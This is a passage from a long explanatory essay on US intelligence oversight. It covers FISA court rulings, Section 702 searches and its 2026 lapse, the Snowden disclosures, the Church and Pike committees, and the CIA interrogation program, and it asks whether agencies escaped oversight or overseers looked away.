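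But hiding the method from terrorists also meant hiding from some 300 million people that the government held records of their calls. The government could have described the power without naming targets, companies or search techniques, as Congress does when it passes a wiretapping law. Terrorists already had reason to fear that the NSA was watching their phones. Senators Wyden and Udall sat on one of the intelligence committees, but the rules kept them from telling the public what they learned there.

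### The publication rule

The USA FREEDOM Act, the 2015 law that ended the telephone program, also requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the attorney general, to review every secret FISA court decision that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable. If national security rules that out, the government must at least publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation. Congress has since added a 180-day deadline.

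The government had already released some opinions after Snowden's disclosures, including Kollar-Kotelly's in November 2013, more than nine years after she issued it. Under the new rule it continued to publish important rulings, with redactions and often after a long delay. An October 2018 ruling that faulted the FBI's searches for Americans' messages came out a year later. Despite the delay, its release let Congress and the public debate the FBI's conduct using the court's own words.

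The rule covers only the FISA court and its court of review, so it would not have applied to Yoo's opinion, and it does not cover presidential directives, including classified ones on AI. It also relies on the officials whose programs the court may be criticizing. Even published opinions may not stay available. In December 2025, emptywheel's *Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's Attempted Baby-Splitting Leads to Exploding Diaper* reported that the official link to the 2004 opinion no longer worked, though the FISA court has a copy in an appendix on its own website.

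### The ruling of March 2026

The rule's hardest test so far concerns Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search for those messages. Since 2024, the law has required approval, a written justification and a record for each of these searches.

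On March 17, 2026, the FISA court found that agencies had been getting around these requirements, according to press accounts collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Analysts called up a large set of messages, then used a filter to narrow it to one American's. The court reportedly held that this filtering was a search of that American, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The court still approved another year of collection.

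Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance in its searches for Americans at 98.9 percent and did not mention the court's findings. Laperruque (2026) wrote in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the agencies had not logged the filtered searches as searches, so auditors could not review them. If that is right, the compliance rate covers only the searches that the FBI counted.

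The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to release the opinion by May 15, but it did not. In July, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he expected the opinion to come out before the legal deadline of September 13, but the government missed that date too. On October 26, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation from Blanche and from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump had just chosen to lead his "Super Intelligence Force". The government was reportedly appealing the ruling, but that does not explain the delay well, because the appeal had already been reported in April, three months before Blanche said he expected a release.

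Wyden has also warned about a secret interpretation of Section 702, which some reporters confused with the March ruling, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). In a letter to colleagues that spring, he wrote that "multiple administrations" had relied on the interpretation and that it affects Americans' privacy. The public does not know what it allows. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Mother Jones that Wyden's past warnings about secret interpretations had proved right. That record is a reason to take his new warning seriously, but outsiders can't tell from it how bad the problem is.

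On June 3, Wyden urged his fellow senators to read his classified account of the March ruling before voting on whether to renew Section 702. Two days later the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up a House bill to renew it, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, and the law lapsed on June 12. Another reason, besides the secrecy, was that House Democrats had refused to back a short extension because they objected to Bill Pulte, then the acting intelligence director.

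Collection has nevertheless continued, because the court's March approval is valid until March 17, 2027. The program therefore depends on an order whose opinion the public cannot read. EPIC sued to obtain the opinion on November 24, 2026, while supporters of Section 702 in Congress were looking for a larger bill to attach its renewal to.

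## What did the Snowden disclosures show about the checks created after 1975?

By 2013 the intelligence committees were more than 35 years old and the FISA court was 35. The 1980 law that Reagan's staff evaded over Iran also required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Outsiders could not tell how well these checks worked until June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The main programs in those documents, unlike SHAMROCK, had a court's approval, and the committees knew of them, but it was unclear how effective that approval was as a check.

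### Three kinds of collection

On June 5 the Guardian published a FISA court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day for about three months. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The order relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act and the secret interpretation of the word "relevant". The FISA court had renewed such orders since 2006, and the intelligence and judiciary committees had heard about them in classified briefings.

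The next day the Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM, which collects messages from internet companies. NSA slides listed nine of them, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. According to one slide, the agency collected "directly from the servers", which the companies denied. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency inside the executive branch, explained the program more clearly in 2014. The government sends a company a *selector*, such as a foreigner's email address, and the company must hand over the messages to and from it. Section 702, which Congress passed openly in 2008 and renewed in 2012, authorizes the program. Each year the FISA court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling their messages, but it does not approve individual targets. The committees received regular reports.

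The NSA also uses Section 702 to collect messages from the cables that carry internet traffic through the United States. Telephone companies must help the NSA scan this traffic for selectors. The same court and committees oversaw this *upstream* collection, but the court did not learn until 2011 what the NSA was collecting this way.

Snowden's documents also described cable taps abroad. In October 2013 the Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links among Google's overseas data centers and among Yahoo's. Collection of that kind is normally conducted under Executive Order 12333, and the FISA court does not oversee it.

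### How a search of the telephone records worked

An NSA analyst had to start any search of the call records from a "seed" number, and a designated official first had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to certain terrorist groups. The search then returned every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group.

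If each telephone has 75 contacts, the third round alone reaches 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers, from a single seed. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, a figure officials cited as evidence of restraint. On the same assumption, and ignoring overlap, 300 seeds would collect the records of more than 120 million numbers. The results went into a second database, which analysts could search without having to show any further grounds for suspicion.

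### The suspicion rule that the NSA did not follow

The FISA court had allowed the NSA to hold telephone records in bulk because the suspicion rule would limit their use. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking the rule from the start. Every day the agency compared the new records with an "alert list" of telephone numbers. The list then held 17,835 numbers, but only 1,935 of them satisfied the rule.

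The government had told the court that every number on the list met the standard. The NSA said that its staff had thought the rule covered only records already in the archive, and that no single person had understood the whole technical system. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the first explanation "strains credulity". He concluded in an order of March 2, 2009 that the safeguards had been violated so often that this part of the program had "never functioned effectively".

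Walton let the collection continue, but for the next six months the NSA had to get the court's approval before each search, except to deal with an imminent threat to life. The court could impose a real penalty once it knew the facts. But it had no inspectors of its own, and for more than two and a half years it had renewed the program based on a false description. It learned the truth because government lawyers noticed the problem and reported it.

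### Domestic messages on the cables

In 2011 the government told the court that upstream collection sometimes took in whole bundles of messages, because internet traffic often travels that way. If someone's inbox crossed a cable as one bundle and one email in it contained a selector, the NSA collected the whole inbox.

By then the agency was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 9 percent of them upstream. It reviewed a sample of roughly 50,000 upstream transactions. From the results, Judge John Bates estimated that it could be collecting as many as 56,000 messages a year sent entirely between people inside the country, although Congress had written Section 702 for surveillance of foreigners abroad. That is about one in every 4,500 communications acquired under the law.

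Bates ruled on October 3, 2011, that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major program. The NSA agreed to separate the riskiest bundles and delete them sooner, and Bates approved the new rules in November.

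This is the best example from these years of the court doing its job, because a judge found a violation and the agency changed its practice. But analysts later broke the new rules by searching upstream data for information about Americans. When the court learned of this in 2016, it criticized the NSA for an institutional "lack of candor". In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. Congress banned the practice in 2024, and the NSA has not resumed it, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

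### Clapper's answer

On March 12, 2013, at a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper said, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly." At the time, the NSA was collecting the telephone records of many millions of Americans.

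Clapper gave two explanations after the Verizon order came out. In a television interview on June 9, he said he had answered in the "least untruthful" way he could. He also suggested that "collect" meant something like taking a book off the shelf and opening it, so that records nobody had looked at did not count. In a letter to the committee later that month, he called his answer "clearly erroneous" and wrote that he had been thinking of the content of messages, not Section 215.

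These accounts are hard to reconcile, since in the first Clapper chose his words to protect a secret and in the second he misunderstood the question. Wyden's staff had sent him the question a day ahead and offered him a chance to correct his answer afterward, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. He could not lawfully confirm a classified program in an open hearing, but he could have offered to answer in private, as intelligence officials often do.

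Clapper misled the public and members of Congress who had not read the classified papers. He did not deceive the committee, whose members had access to the facts, but none of the senators who knew the truth corrected him in public. The Justice Department never charged him.

### Fifty-four plots

Defenders of the programs mainly argued that they saved lives. In June 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said they had contributed to understanding or disrupting 54 terrorist "events". The figure combined cases involving the telephone records with cases involving Section 702, and some politicians soon described it as 54 attacks that the NSA had prevented. By Alexander's own breakdown, 42 were plots and most of the rest involved support for terrorists, such as sending money. Only 13 of the 54 events were connected to the United States. That October he agreed before the Senate Judiciary Committee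 that the telephone records had been decisive in perhaps one or two cases.

The oversight board, whose members could see classified evidence, examined the two programs separately in 2014. It could not find "a single instance" in which the telephone program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had helped send about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

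Three of the board's five members concluded that the program was unlawful and should end. The other two disagreed, partly because records can be useful even when they don't stop a plot. After an attack, for instance, investigators can use them to quickly establish that the attackers had no accomplices in the country. The majority thought this benefit was too small to justify collecting records in bulk.

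Section 702 did much better. The board found that it had helped the government discover previously unknown terrorists and plots, and had supplied the first lead in about 30 cases. The claim of 54 plots had therefore given the telephone program credit for successes that came mostly from Section 702.

### What the courts and Congress did next

Before the disclosures, almost nobody could challenge these programs in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit against Section 702, 5-4, because the lawyers and journalists who had brought it could not prove that the government was reading their messages. The government's lawyer had assured the justices that others could bring a challenge, because prosecutors would notify defendants when they used evidence from Section 702. Prosecutors had not been notifying defendants, and the Justice Department changed its practice that autumn.

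The Verizon order removed this obstacle for the telephone program. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the NSA had its records. In May 2015 it won the ruling that Section 215 did not authorize the program. In September 2020 another appeals court agreed in Moalin's case that the collection had been illegal, and said it might also have violated the Constitution. But the court upheld his conviction because it found that the telephone records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. The judges had read the classified file, and they said the file did not support the impression some officials had given of the program's importance to the case.

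In June 2015, within a month of the first ruling, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned the bulk collection of telephone records and left them with the companies. The NSA could still obtain records of a suspicious number's contacts, and of their contacts, if the FISA court approved that number first. The act also required the publication of the court's important opinions and let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. The NSA gave up the narrower program in 2019, after companies had repeatedly sent it records it had no right to receive. Section 215 expired in March 2020.

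### Did three branches approve?

In June 2013 President Obama defended the programs by saying that Congress had repeatedly authorized them and that judges supervised them. Much of this was true. By the administration's count that August, 14 judges had approved the telephone program 34 times. Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, and presidents of both parties had used it. On this reading, Snowden exposed policies that some people disliked but elected officials had chosen, rather than agencies that were out of control.

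The other reading is that consent counts for little when the people giving it have been misinformed. The FISA court had a false account of the alert list for almost three years, and of upstream collection for about as long. The Supreme Court heard an incorrect assurance. Many members of Congress voted to renew Section 215 in 2011 without knowing how the government interpreted it. In 2013, Clapper publicly denied that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans.

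False information was only part of the problem. Walton knew in March 2009 that the NSA had broken the rules for years, and he and his colleagues kept approving the telephone program. The committees received the court's findings and still supported renewal. The stronger complaint about the years after 2009 is that the judges and committees heard only the government's side. No opposing lawyer challenged its reading of the statute, and no independent analyst tested its claims about the program's value. The telephone program ended less than two years after a regular court and the oversight board had examined those two points.

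### Searching for Americans under Section 702

Section 702 survived the disclosures, and the argument over it moved from collection to the FBI's searches of the collected data for Americans' messages. The FBI can run these searches, which the government calls queries, without a warrant. Critics call them "backdoor searches" because investigators would need a warrant to collect an American's messages directly.

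The yearly counts run from December to November. The two earliest below come from NTD's *FBI Warrantless Searches of Americans Dropped 96 Percent in 2022*, which took them from an official report. The rest come from the government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | about 2,960,000 |
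| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 peak is partly misleading because about 1.9 million of that year's searches concerned possible victims of foreign hackers who had attacked American infrastructure. CyberScoop's *FBI queries for Americans' digital data drops* gives a higher figure for 2021, 3.4 million, probably because it includes repeated searches. The FBI later removed these from its count, so an email address that agents look up ten times now counts once.

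Many of the searches broke the rules, which require a specific reason to expect that a search will find foreign intelligence. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* lists more than 70,000 such violations in March 2017, connected with security checks on people who needed access to FBI buildings. It also reports that the Justice Department found more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. Agents looked up people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, people suspected of taking part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that more than two dozen advocacy groups cited the donor searches in a November 2026 letter, along with searches for journalists and members of Congress.

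These abuses are milder than those of the 1960s in that a search for a protester finds only messages the government already holds because a foreign target was involved. For that reason, the oversight board unanimously concluded in 2014 that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent". It is still troubling that agents searched foreign intelligence for people because they had protested or given money to a candidate.

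### Rule changes and the missing searches

In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its computer systems so that searches no longer included Section 702 data unless agents chose to add it. It also required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote stricter rules into the law. An amendment that would have required a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, and the Senate passed the bill 60 to 34.

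The 2024 law banned most searches that seek only evidence of a crime. But it also required more kinds of business to help with collection, including some that merely have access to equipment that carries or stores messages, and it let the government use Section 702 against the international drug trade. The number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

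According to official figures, the rules for searches worked. In a 2026 report, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put compliance at 98.5 percent for April to November 2024. The Justice Department now audits every search for an American that the FBI reports. The board's staff wrote the report because the board no longer had enough members to vote on it. They also noted that some agents may be avoiding legitimate searches because of the paperwork and a fear of being punished for a mistake.

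But the figures leave out searches that agents ran through filters. In August 2024, according to Just Security, Justice Department lawyers learned that agents were using an "advanced filter function" to pick out messages from a foreign target's communications. The FBI neither logged nor audited these searches. Goitein (2026) told Congress that nobody knows how many concerned Americans or how many broke the rules. The department shut that tool down, but the FBI was reportedly using a similar one when the court ruled in March 2026. The Brennan Center says the NSA and CIA reportedly had such tools too. Part of the fall after 2023 could therefore reflect agents moving to a tool whose searches nobody counted. This doubt applies less to the earlier fall of more than 90 percent.

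Recorded searches also rose by about a third in 2025, an increase that ODNI called slight. "Sensitive" searches, which involve people or groups such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 to 839. That increase may be innocent, since foreign hackers often target such people, but the published figures do not show how many of these searches were meant to protect someone. A senator's speech in the GovInfo record gives a much larger total for 2025, more than 23,000 warrantless searches. That total seems to be larger because it adds searches by the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center to the FBI's.

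### The lapse of 2026

Congress did not agree on a renewal by April 2026, so it postponed the deadline to June 12. On April 29 the House had voted 235 to 191 to extend the law for three years. Banner and Backbone reports that the bill would have had the Director of National Intelligence's office review every FBI search for an American each month and would have made knowing violations a crime, but it did not require a warrant. On June 5 the Senate refused to take up the bill, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that a short extension failed in the House six days later. The law then lapsed.

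Companies must still comply until the FISA court's existing approval runs out in March 2027, and they keep their protection from lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 it had such orders for only about 600 targets, so it would probably have to drop most of the nearly 350,000 people and groups it monitors under Section 702. That would be a serious loss, because NSA information from Section 702 appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

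On June 6 the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would bring back surveillance on the president's word alone, the problem FISA was meant to solve in 1978, this time at the request of two of the Senate's main overseers.

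In November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection but warned that companies might start refusing to comply. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted a renewal before the new Congress met in January. Himes predicted that the next Congress would pass a "very different" law. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Advocacy groups objected that this would deny members a separate vote on requiring warrants.

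## Did the agencies escape oversight, or did the overseers look away?

Before 2013 the FISA court approved surveillance based on false descriptions, and it kept approving it after learning the truth. Throughout the record since 1945, there are repeated cases of agencies escaping oversight and of overseers looking away, and people who have studied it disagree about which explains more. The argument goes back to 1975, when Senate and House committees investigated the CIA at the same time and their chairmen reached opposite conclusions.

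### The rogue elephant

On July 18, 1975, Church called the CIA a "rogue elephant". *Senator Church Calls CIA "Rogue Elephant"*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, explains that he meant its covert actions were illegal and lacked proper presidential authority. Some Republicans shared this worry. *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*, in The Nation, recounts that Howard Baker, who sat on Church's committee, spoke of his "shuddering fear" that the agency was out of control.

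The Church Committee found good evidence that the agencies escaped oversight. In the 1950s the CIA told Postmaster General Arthur Summerfield about a project to photograph the outsides of letters. Within about a year it was opening the letters, and it never told him. The CIA and the NSA later hid their interception programs from Nixon. The FBI had a "Do Not File" procedure for sensitive papers, which let headquarters keep control of its agents while leaving outsiders little to find. According to former Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach, Hoover thought he had enough authority for an activity if any attorney general had ever approved something like it, or had received a memorandum from which he might have guessed at it.

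But Church soon changed his emphasis. When he released the final report in April 1976, he said that the agencies' immunity from congressional oversight had been a basic reason for their misdeeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. This differs from saying the agencies were out of control, because an agency that Congress never checks may still be doing what the president wants. Today in Civil Liberties History says that Church later repudiated the "rogue elephant" remark.

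### The Pike Committee's answer

The House's first attempt at an investigation collapsed because its chairman, Lucien Nedzi, turned out to have known about the abuses. In June 1975 the New York Times reported that the CIA's director, William Colby, had briefed Nedzi on the "family jewels" in 1973, when Nedzi headed the House subcommittee on intelligence. His fellow Democrats revolted, and he resigned as chairman. The House rejected his resignation by 290 votes to 64, but he refused to continue, and in July the House created a new committee under Otis Pike, a New York Democrat. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines, 1998), by the CIA's historian, describes these events.

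Representative Otis Pike wanted to know what intelligence cost and whether it was any good. He wrote to CIA director William Colby that he had looked for the CIA in the index of the federal budget and had not found it. The head of Congress's auditing office testified that he had no idea how much the CIA spent. Pike's committee concluded that spending on foreign intelligence was three or four times what Congress had been told.

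The committee fought constantly with the White House over documents. In September it published part of a 1973 CIA summary, including four words about Egyptian communications that officials considered secret. Ford cut off the committee's access to classified papers, although Henry Kissinger had already leaked the same information to two journalists. Two weeks later the two sides settled, agreeing that the president would decide any future dispute over publication.

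After reviewing ten years of covert action, the Pike Committee reported that the CIA, "far from being out of control", had been "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser, and that the White House had sometimes forced operations on a reluctant agency. Pike had at first privately thought, like Church, that the CIA was a rogue elephant, but he came to believe that it "never did anything the White House didn't want."

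The House never released the report. On January 23, 1976, the committee voted to publish it, by 9 to 4 according to The New York Review of Books. Haines gives the vote as 9 to 7, but the committee had only 13 members. Six days later the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the president had cleared it, and in February The Village Voice printed a leaked copy.

Pike's verdict deserves some weight, even though a CIA historian has an obvious reason to like it, because it came from a committee that detested the agency's secrecy and whose staff CIA officers detested in return. But Pike's "never" is too strong. His investigators concentrated on foreign operations, such as aid to Kurdish rebels in Iraq, which normally went through a White House committee for approval. The CIA's mail opening did not go through that committee, and the agency deceived Nixon about it.

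### Presidents who arranged not to know

Both chairmen were asking whether the president had approved what the agency did. Presidents had made that question hard to answer. Under the doctrine of plausible denial, officials planned covert operations so that both the government and the president could disown them. Richard Helms, the former CIA director, described the White House committee that approved them as a "circuit-breaker" that protected the president when operations failed. According to the Church Committee's *The President's Office*, Bromley Smith, who served on the National Security Council staff from 1958 to 1969, told the investigators that the government could do certain things "that the President was not advised of". But Kissinger testified that Nixon had personally approved every covert operation between 1972 and 1974, and said he was almost certain earlier presidents had done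 the same.

This leaves room for a third explanation besides disobedience and orders. Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for Church, listed it in his book on the committee as "misunderstanding," in which a subordinate mistakes an official's hint for an instruction. Gary Hart blamed presidential authority for the assassination plots, but in his interview with Robarge he compared the president's part to Henry II's complaint about a troublesome priest, after which four knights killed Thomas Becket. A leader who speaks that way can later say, with some truth, that he never ordered a killing.

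### Overseers who preferred not to know

Senator John Stennis, who did not want to hear about the CIA's operation in 1973, was one of the few legislators whose job was to watch the agency. The Nation quotes him as saying that a country that decides to have an intelligence agency must protect it and "shut your eyes some and take what is coming". J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, responded to news of CIA subversion in Chile by saying that he disapproved of meddling in other people's elections, but that it was "a long-continued practice" (*Church Committee Created* quotes both men).

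Other overseers did much the same. The CIA wanted to tell J. Edward Day, a later postmaster general, about the mail opening, but when he heard it was secret, he said he would rather not know. Under an agreement that lasted from 1954 to 1975, the Justice Department let the CIA withhold the names of employees who had almost certainly committed crimes, if prosecuting them would reveal highly classified information.

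The House appropriations subcommittee that Hoover briefed in secret was no more curious. The Church Committee thought he had told the subcommittee more about COINTELPRO than he told the Justice Department or the White House, and an FBI official who attended recalled "no critical comment". In 1971 the subcommittee's chairman, John Rooney, answered "Why not?" when a television interviewer asked whether it was proper for the FBI to pass him information from taps on Martin Luther King Jr.

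Senator Edward Long of Missouri was investigating wiretapping in 1966. According to an FBI memorandum, he promised a delegation from the bureau that he would not embarrass it, and agreed not to call its witnesses. The memorandum's author had a motive to exaggerate his own success. Even this tame inquiry had some effect. The CIA considered suspending its mail opening, and stopped considering it when the chief postal inspector predicted that the investigation would "soon cool off". Hoover stopped bugging King's hotel rooms at about the time his aides were trying to head off Long's hearings.

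President Johnson's staff also knew that the FBI was spreading material about King's private life. In November 1964 Katzenbach and a colleague told Johnson that the bureau was offering recordings to reporters. Johnson promised to take it up with Hoover, but neither Katzenbach nor his colleague ever learned whether he did. Bill Moyers, a Johnson aide, testified that he "never questioned" the propriety of circulating such material.

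### Why a legislator might not look

Legislators might neglect intelligence for sensible reasons, not only out of cowardice or deference. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways to supervise an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators look for violations themselves by reading files and holding routine hearings. With a "fire alarm", they set up rules that let citizens, companies and interest groups complain, and act when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on programs that turn out to be fine, while alarms direct them to problems that voters care about and will thank them for fixing.

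Congress can oversee farm subsidies tolerably well by waiting for complaints, because farmers know when a check fails to arrive. Secrecy prevents most such complaints about intelligence agencies, so they need routine inspections more than other agencies do, but legislators have little to gain by conducting them.

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, explained why in *Eyes on Spies* (2011). Few voters choose a candidate for her work on intelligence, no large interest group rewards it, and members cannot boast about classified successes. Members need years to learn a technical subject that they could hardly have studied beforehand, and term limits on the House committee push them off it as they become competent. The intelligence committees also have little control over money, because other committees handle appropriations. On Zegart's account, oversight can be weak even if no member is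 lazy or captured by the agencies.

Johnson (2004), in *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies*, argued against theorists who thought Congress could build its wishes into an agency when creating it. He found that weak legislative review during the Cold War had allowed a dangerous erosion of civil liberties. Elsewhere he wrote that oversight efforts come in bursts, with long quiet spells between scandals, and vary greatly from one member to the next. He described members as "ostriches", who would rather not look; "cheerleaders", who look only for things to praise; "lemon-suckers", who find fault with everything; and "guardians", who both support and criticize.

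Members of Congress can change type. Barry Goldwater, whom Johnson classes as an ostrich, voted against creating the Senate Intelligence Committee and later chaired it. But in 1984 he wrote a furious letter to the CIA's director about the mining of Nicaragua's harbors.

The pattern continued after the Cold War. In 2006, after the press had exposed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, the Senate Judiciary Committee held several public hearings on it and the Senate Intelligence Committee held none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence is Broken* notes this in discussing a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. That report concluded that Congress had the tools it needed and was "simply not using them". The criticism is only partly fair to the Intelligence Committee, which does most of its work in closed session, though closed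 hearings do not alert the public.

### The CIA's interrogation program

The CIA's interrogation program after September 11, 2001, is a hard test for both theses, because almost every overseer knew something about it but hardly any had the full facts. Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists in September 2001. In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel approved a list of harsh techniques, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a bound prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. CIA interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, their first prisoner, at least 83 times that month.

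The CIA first described the techniques to Congress in September, after it had used them. On the two intelligence committees, it told only the chairmen, the senior minority members and a few staff. The participants disagree about what they heard. Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the briefers told her the CIA was not using waterboarding. Porter Goss, the committee's Republican chairman, said the members had understood what the CIA was doing and supported it.

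The next February Pelosi's successor, Jane Harman, wrote to the CIA's general counsel to ask whether the president had approved the techniques and to urge the agency not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations. She got no clear answer. In the Senate, the outgoing chairman had suggested that the committee assess the program itself, but according to a CIA record, his successor, Pat Roberts, saw no reason to. The full committees heard about the techniques only in September 2006, just before Bush publicly acknowledged the program.

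In November 2005, Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, had 92 interrogation tapes destroyed, against the advice of White House lawyers and while a senator was proposing an independent commission on detention. When the New York Times revealed this in December 2007, the CIA said that written cables described the interrogations just as well. Senate Intelligence Committee staff read the cables, and their findings led the committee to open a full investigation in 2009.

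The study took more than five years and drew on about six million pages of CIA records. It runs to about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages in December 2014. The study found that the CIA had held at least 119 prisoners and used the harsh techniques on at least 39. It also found that the interrogations were more brutal than the agency had told policymakers, that the agency had given inaccurate information to the Justice Department, whose legal approval depended on it, and that the agency had impeded oversight by Congress and the White House. The committee examined the 20 counterterrorism successes that the CIA had cited most often to defend the program, and found each claim wrong in some fundamental respect. The CIA's count of its prisoners was also unreliable. In 2009, a CIA officer told the director, Michael Hayden, that the number was higher than the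 98 the agency had been reporting, and Hayden told him to keep it at 98, according to the officer's email.

The CIA had written a long rebuttal in 2013, which it published alongside the summary. It admitted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had made serious mistakes and had sometimes given wrong information, but denied systematically misleading anyone. It said that prisoners subjected to the techniques had supplied useful intelligence, and that nobody could know whether other methods would have produced it. Republicans on the committee, most of whom rejected the study, complained that the staff had interviewed none of the officials involved. This is a defect, although a criminal investigation had made interviews difficult. It matters less for the findings about misstatements, which rest on comparing the CIA's statements with its own cables.

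The worst confrontation came during the study. Senate staff worked in a CIA-provided building, on a network that was supposed to be closed to agency officials. They came across drafts of an internal CIA review that agreed with some of their criticisms. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairwoman, that agency personnel had searched the staff's part of the network to find out how the staff had got the drafts. The CIA's acting general counsel also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. In March Feinstein accused the agency on the Senate floor of spying on its overseers, and Brennan denied it. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had gained improper access to the staff's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department declined to prosecute either side, and a review board appointed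 by Brennan recommended no discipline for the five.

### Who knew

The table shows who knew of the main programs while they were running. "No" means investigators found no sign of knowledge. Before 1976 there were no permanent intelligence committees, so entries for earlier programs refer to other committees.

| Program | President | Attorney general | Committee leaders | Full committees | A court | Verdict |
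|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK, 1945–75 | Truman, apparently | Unclear | Two, in 1948 | One, partly, in 1948 | No | Both |
| CIA mail opening, 1953–73 | No; Nixon misled | Disputed | No | No | No | Escape |
| COINTELPRO, 1956–71 | Partly | Partly | Partly | One subcommittee, partly | No | Both |
| CHAOS, 1967–73 | Saw reports | Unclear | No | No | No | Both |
| NSA watch list, 1967–73 | No | Two, in general terms | No | No | No | Both |
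| Iran-Contra, 1984–86 | Mostly | Iran sales | No | No | No | Escape |
| Stellar Wind, 2001–07 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until 2006 | Presiding judge | Both |
| CIA interrogation, 2002–09 | Disputed | Yes, misinformed | Partly | Not until 2006 | No | Both, mostly escape |
| Telephone records, 2006–13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, misled until 2009 | Both, mostly acquiescence |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. On COINTELPRO, the officials who received Hoover's letters have some excuse, because the letters were vague. The House subcommittee has less, because it heard about anonymous mailings and disrupted meetings and approved the funding.

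Iran-Contra counts as escape even though Lee Hamilton's committee dropped its questions too readily, because Robert McFarlane had lied in answer to them.

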